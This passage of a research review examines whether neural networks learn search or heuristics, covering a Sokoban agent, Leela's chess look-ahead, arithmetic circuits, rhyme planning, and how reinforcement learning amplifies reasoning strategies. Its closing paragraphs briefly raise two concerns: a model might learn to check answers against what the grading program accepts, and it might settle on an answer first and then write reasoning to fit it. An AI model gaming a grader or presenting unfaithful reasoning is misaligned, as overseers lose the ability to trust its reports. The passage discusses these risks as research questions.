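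Taufeeque and colleagues followed their agent for much longer, two billion training steps, and compared its success with eight thinking steps to its success with none. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, how it changed depended on the difficulty of the levels.

| Training steps | Ordinary levels solved | Medium levels solved | Benefit of extra time on medium levels | Benefit on hard levels |
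|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | Still growing | Still growing |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | Slowly shrinking | Steady |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | Slowly shrinking | Steady |

The decline on medium levels could have causes other than heuristics displacing search. The agent failed 52% of medium levels at 100 million training steps and 23% at the end. If extra thinking time had let it solve a constant share of those failures, the number of additional levels solved would have fallen by more than half without any change in the planning circuit. At the end of training, six thinking steps still let the agent solve about 29% of the medium levels it otherwise failed, though they also made it fail 3% of those it otherwise solved.

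The agent may also have learned to give itself more time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step carries a small penalty, so circling wastes reward unless the extra time is useful. Most circles began within the first five moves of a level, when the agent's plan was worse than usual, and the plan improved faster during circles than at other times. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and these agents replaced many of their circles with waiting.

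Training reinforced a penalised behaviour that gives the planning circuit more time, which is some evidence of amplification. This could also explain part of the declining curve, because forced waiting helps an agent less if it already waits when it needs to. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent develops better heuristics for *when* to think on medium levels. If so, the new heuristics give the search more time where it helps rather than replacing it.

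None of these studies measured the strength of planning and of heuristics separately across checkpoints. Bush and colleagues tracked plans but not heuristics, and stopped at 50 million steps. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of extra thinking time, which began to shrink in their agent well after that point, but did not report how the plan representations changed over training. It would help to wipe the path channels at successive checkpoints and to test each checkpoint on levels like those with the blocked corridor. If heuristics were displacing the search, wiping the channels should do less damage at later checkpoints on levels that the agent still solved.

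### Look-ahead and caution in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network trains on games the program plays against itself, and it learns to predict how often the tree search examined each move. Because AlphaZero has the same arrangement, Vendrov doubted whether its network searches when it runs alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested Leela's network without the tree search and found that it represents future moves within a single forward pass.

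They used puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, then copied the network's activity on one square from the altered position into the original. Copying the activity on the square of a future move had an unusually large effect on the odds of the correct first move. Certain attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela finds a single best line, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

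The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) removed the contributions of Leela's later layers to see which move it would choose at each depth. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using much the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

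Most forgotten puzzles (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions and found that the look-ahead still worked, with somewhat smaller effects. They also found that late layers increasingly favour safe play over aggression. When they steered the network's activity against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good causal evidence that a learned preference for safety can outweigh a correct answer from look-ahead.

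Forgotten puzzles are mistakes by the standard of training too, because the training target would put almost all of its weight on the correct move. But the last three of the 15 layers, where the preference for safety is strongest, also add much of the network's skill. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, these three raised its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, from 1,117 to 2,268. If a cautious preference helps in most positions and fails only in rare ones, the rare ones create little gradient against it, just as hard junctions create little gradient against an exit rule when they are scarce.

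But "forgetting" here happens between layers of a finished network. It doesn't show that Leela relied more on look-ahead earlier in training, or that a growing preference for safety reduced that reliance. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tests on versions of the network from different stages of training.

### Search or a set of learned patterns?

Some evidence suggests that these networks have learned many patterns that only resemble planning. Taufeeque and colleagues could read future box movements from a Sokoban network that has no memory and starts its computation afresh at each move, so a readable plan doesn't show that a network continues a search from one move to the next. Their DRC agent's failures also fit this view. When they adapted it to larger grids and tested it on simple zigzag corridors, it solved every one up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onwards, however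 long it waited. In one ordinary level, it kept removing one box from a target to make room for another, then swapping them back.

However, the plans adapt to situations that no training level contained. Bush and colleagues' agent formed routes on boards with no player and on boards with extra boxes. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-level, the agent found another route. A store of complete solutions wouldn't do this. The mechanism found in 2025 reconciles the two kinds of evidence. Each filter applies a simple learned pattern, such as extending a path by one square, but applying these patterns repeatedly produces new routes and abandons bad ones. For Sokoban, a search built from local patterns fits the evidence better than either pure search or a store of complete solutions.

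The chess evidence is less decisive. A memorised tactical pattern, such as a sacrifice followed by a particular checkmate, would also involve the squares of later moves, so disturbing those squares could make the first move less likely even if the network never compares lines. The alternative lines that Cruz reports make memorised patterns less likely to be the whole explanation, but nobody has described Leela's look-ahead in the same step-by-step detail as the Sokoban agent's planning.

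Transformers that solve mazes provide still less evidence of search. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) found that the best of its small models encode which squares connect to which, a map that probes can read from early layers. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) confirmed, by editing these features, that the models use them. Adding a feature was easier than suppressing one. The models could handle more connections than any training maze had when the researchers added them to the internal map, but failed when given the same mazes as ordinary input. A path search could use such a map, but so could a rule that chooses the next square by its direction from the exit.

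All these results come from tasks where search is unusually valuable. Sokoban levels are new each time and mistakes can't be undone, much like the randomised mazes that Vendrov treated as an exception to his argument about computing budgets. The DRC agent's repeated layers and grid-shaped memory also suit a procedure that extends routes square by square, and Leela learns directly from the results of a tree search. In each case, looking ahead can correct errors that heuristics leave, so training should favour keeping the search. That advantage could be much smaller where a rule that needs little computation is almost always right. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

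## Language models: heuristic circuits and search in written reasoning

Training on ordinary text favors search less than training on Sokoban does, because a simple rule is often enough to predict the next word. A language model could still search within a single forward pass, where a circuit might compare candidates before the model outputs a token (a word or part of a word). It could also search in the text it writes while working on a problem, by proposing an answer, testing it and trying another. Researchers have found mostly heuristics within forward passes and much clearer signs of search in written reasoning.

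### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one pass, without writing out any working. They replaced each component's activity in turn with its activity on a different problem, and kept the components that affected the answer most. In Llama3-8B, the resulting circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance when they replaced everything else with average activity. In the second half of the network, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough for correct answers.

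Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One of them, for example, raises the logits of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. A few crude rules like this can pick out a single answer. Suppose one rule adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for every number ending in 8, and a third for every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The correct answer, 158, is the only number that satisfies all three rules, so its logit rises by 6 and no other rises by more than 4.

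Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums those neurons should help with, and by less on other sums. Most answers stayed correct because several unrelated rules supported each one. Many circuits therefore share control of the output, and none of them performs a search.

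In modular addition, by contrast, a single formula displaced memorisation. Other researchers had found trigonometric features in language models fine-tuned on addition, but Nikankin and colleagues think these are only part of a larger mechanism. They also warn that their categories reflect patterns people can recognise. The models they studied represent a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it harder to add digit by digit. A model with a separate token for each digit might learn a different method.

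### Heuristics over the course of pretraining

To find out whether the heuristics had replaced another mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, versions of the model saved during training. They examined one every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons of the final mechanism took on their roles gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that would keep their role to the end supplied, on average, 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint.

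This is good evidence that no other circuit could do the arithmetic alone after step 23,000. It doesn't rule out a different method in the first sixth of training, or a circuit too weak to produce the answer by itself. Still, the gradual growth fits the low-hanging-fruit argument well, because each neuron lowers the loss a little on its own.

Mircea and colleagues tested their account of shared gradients on language models and report that it can explain how circuits emerge in them. Like Pope's argument about general circuits, their account implies that training would favour a broad rule, such as one that detects even answers, as well as a search.

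### Two-step reasoning and planned rhymes

Some circuits inside a forward pass do more than match patterns. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement model in which 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret, stand in for the neurons. They traced which features influenced which others on a particular prompt, then checked the result by changing those features in the real model.

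In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that led to "Austin" without the intermediate step. The two-step circuit and the shortcut supported the same answer, as the path search and the exit rule do at easy junctions.

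Their study of rhyme comes closer to search. They asked Claude for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" instead. Steering the model towards a different final word worked only at the line break.

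So the model had more than one candidate word available and used them ahead of time. But the experiments don't show it scoring the candidates against each other. The sound of "grab it" might favour both words and the carrot in the first line might favour "rabbit", so adding the two influences would be enough to choose. That would be a heuristic circuit, in the sense used for the maze network, but one that affects much later output. It is also unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

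According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a later study of open models, a model plans successfully if it does two things: it represents the goal word early in a way that affects whether it later writes that word, and it chooses intermediate words that make the goal word more likely. The study reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked more narrowly whether models use what they encode at the line break. They trained probes on couplets from three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme much better from activity at the line break than from activity just after it. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in 63% of completions at the most effective layer,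 though the estimate rests on only five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that these models barely used the information about the rhyme at the line break. They took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout.

In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity there.

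A model could also look back at the rhyming word as it writes and still choose its words to suit the ending. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested for this by steering features for the rhyme and comparing the words that came before it. Steering changed these words more than random sampling did in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion. Larger models seem more likely to write towards a rhyme, but each model was trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show that planning grows at the expense of heuristics within one network.

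### Search across written text

A model that writes out its reasoning receives its own words as input, so it can carry out a search even if every forward pass uses only heuristics. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, the task might be to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A model might write 25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 43, write that this is too high, and then try (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. It has generated two candidates, compared each with the target and kept the second.

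Developers train this kind of reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the responses with correct answers more likely. The usual methods are policy-gradient methods, which change the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress that these methods learn only from responses that the current model itself produces.

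### How policy-gradient training strengthens a strategy

Suppose that a model begins each response by choosing one of several strategies. Strategy *i* has a logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, a probability π<sub>i</sub> and an average reward *R<sub>i</sub>*, which is the share of its responses that are correct. The average reward over all strategies is *R̄* = Σ π<sub>j</sub> *R<sub>j</sub>*. The effect of raising *z<sub>i</sub>* slightly follows from the softmax formula:

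1. The probability of strategy *i* rises at the rate π<sub>i</sub>(1 − π<sub>i</sub>). The probabilities must still sum to 1, so that of each other strategy *j* falls at the rate π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>.
2. Multiplying each change by the reward of its strategy gives the change in the average reward, π<sub>i</sub>(1 − π<sub>i</sub>)*R<sub>i</sub>* − Σ π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>*R<sub>j</sub>*, where the sum covers every strategy except *i*.
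3. Taking out the common factor π<sub>i</sub> leaves

π<sub>i</sub> × (*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R̄*)

The push on a strategy's logit equals how often the model samples the strategy multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. In practice, a training run estimates this push from samples. Each response raises or lowers the logit of the strategy it used, according to how its reward compares with the average, and a common strategy gets more of these updates.

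As an illustration, suppose that checking each candidate solves 60% of puzzles and guessing solves 20%.

| Share of responses that check | Average reward | Excess reward of checking | Push on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.204 | 0.396 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

Checking has the largest advantage when it is rarest, but training then barely reinforces it because the model hardly ever uses it. The same change in a logit also moves a small probability less than one closer to 50%. If training follows the formula exactly, checking takes about eight times as long to reach half of all responses when it starts at 1% as when it starts at 10%, and about 76 times as long when it starts at 0.1%. Early strength matters here for much the same reason as in the multiplicative growth of circuits. Sampling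 adds another obstacle, because with four responses per puzzle, a strategy with a probability of 1% doesn't appear at all on 96% of puzzles.

These figures assume each strategy has its own logit and a fixed success rate. In a real model, strategies share parameters and improve with practice, and common algorithms rescale or limit the updates. But a strategy the model never samples gets no direct reinforcement, however good it is. Ordinary next-word training doesn't have this limitation, because the text supplies the right continuation even when the model would never have produced it.

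### Models that already check and backtrack improve more

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with four responses per puzzle. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

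Another language model labelled four habits in Qwen's and Llama's responses: checking results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. Qwen then checked and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either throughout.

The two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed Llama's behavior directly. Before reinforcement learning, they either fine-tuned it on a small set of worked examples or continued its pretraining on mathematical text.

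| Preparation of Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples with empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Examples with all four habits | Similar to Qwen or better |
| The same habits, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

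The placeholder test makes it unlikely that longer responses alone explain the gain. The wrong solutions are more informative, because they could teach Llama how to check and backtrack but not how to reach the right answer. This is strong evidence that the starting habits cause later improvement, at least in small models on this puzzle. It also fits the formula, because the examples made search-like responses common enough for reinforcement learning to reward them.

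Reinforcement learning strengthened only some of the habits. When the examples contained all four, checking and backtracking grew while subgoals and working backwards declined. Yet when the examples combined backtracking with only one of the declining habits, that habit persisted. The comparison with the average may explain part of this, since a useful habit declines if better ones are available. But a response can contain several habits and receives a single reward, so training can also preserve a habit that merely accompanies a useful one.

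### One format takes over

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) removed a major uncertainty from such comparisons by controlling what the models saw in pretraining. The researchers trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and collections of solved problems. Each collection had its own format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of computer code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to school mathematics problems and counted how often the models used each format.

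One format almost always took over, usually within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose most at the same time. In one of the smaller models, 62% of the initial responses used OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% used TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's still took over. A format that starts in the minority can therefore displace the majority format if it earns more reward.

Other runs don't fit the simple formula. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares hardly changed and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format won and overall accuracy fell. In a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary language won although it was initially the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's.

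If two strategies have fixed success rates, the less accurate one is always below average and should lose. The success rates must therefore have changed during training, or updates to one format must have affected the other. Zhao and colleagues provide some support for the first explanation in a separate comparison, where the models that had seen TinyGSM most often in pretraining gained the most from reinforcement learning. How quickly a strategy improves may thus matter as much as how well it works at the start. A search or a heuristic that works badly at first could therefore win if it improves quickly enough.

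The extent of the takeover also depended on how strongly training penalized departures from the original model's outputs. With a penalty ten times stronger, TinyGSM's format still dominated, but some responses in ordinary language remained, and accuracy was about the same. None of these formats is itself a search, so the experiment shows how strategies compete but doesn't show that training favors search.

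### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They compared trained models with the original models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* responses is correct. The trained models did better with a single response, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

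A small calculation shows how both results can hold. If the original model solves a problem in 1% of its responses, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training moves probability to a strategy that works on other problems, and the success rate on this one drops to 0.1%, that chance falls to 23%. Gains on the other problems easily outweigh the loss with a single attempt, which is less than one percentage point. In one of the training runs, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

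A model given many attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one response contained valid reasoning. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to responses written by the trained model, though this test used only two problems. They conclude that the training made existing reasoning more reliable without adding new kinds.

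By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model did better than its original version at every *k* tested. Such training can introduce a strategy directly, as Gandhi and colleagues' examples did, so the model does not have to sample it first.

The evidence that reinforcement learning makes existing strategies more common is stronger than the evidence that it adds nothing new. Zhao and colleagues found that pass@64 improved on difficult competition problems after training on easier ones, although single-attempt accuracy barely changed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training follows a planned sequence of tasks, called a curriculum. The formula suggests how this might work. A strategy that almost never succeeds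 on hard problems might often succeed on easier ones, and once training on the easier problems has made it common, the model will try it more often on the hard ones. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much longer training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, would change their result.

The distinction matters less for amplification than the dispute suggests. A model that backtracks in one response out of a thousand may, by a lenient enough test, have the same abilities as one that backtracks in nearly all of them, but the two behave very differently.

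### From a written habit to a circuit

If a model writes checks more often after reinforcement learning, that doesn't show which circuit training strengthened. Training might improve the circuits that compare a candidate with the target, or it might leave them unchanged and strengthen a circuit that starts a check by writing something like "let's verify". The strengthened circuit in the second case could be a simple heuristic for when to use a search that the model could already perform.

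A model can also stop writing out a check while still performing it. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote that a result was too high before it tried another. Later it often listed attempts without comment until it found the right answer. The model still had to detect when it had reached the target, but a count of written checks would miss these comparisons.

The opposite error is also possible, because the written steps may not have produced the answer. A reader of Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggested that Claude sometimes does mathematics the way it writes rhymes, settling on a number first and then finding steps that lead to it. Ablation could help distinguish these cases. If researchers found the components that compare candidates with the target, or those that start a check, they could disable each set at successive checkpoints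 and see whether accuracy came to depend on it more.

A stronger search also does not have to come with its own objective. In Countdown, the prompt supplies the target, and a model that checks its candidates against 32 in one puzzle can check them against 75 in the next. This resembles Wentworth's retargetable search, with a goal that lasts only as long as the puzzle. Reinforcement learning could also reward checks against a different criterion, such as whether an answer looks like one the grading program accepts, as long as that criterion picked out the same answers in training. To tell which criterion a model uses, researchers would need puzzles where the two criteria pick out different answers.
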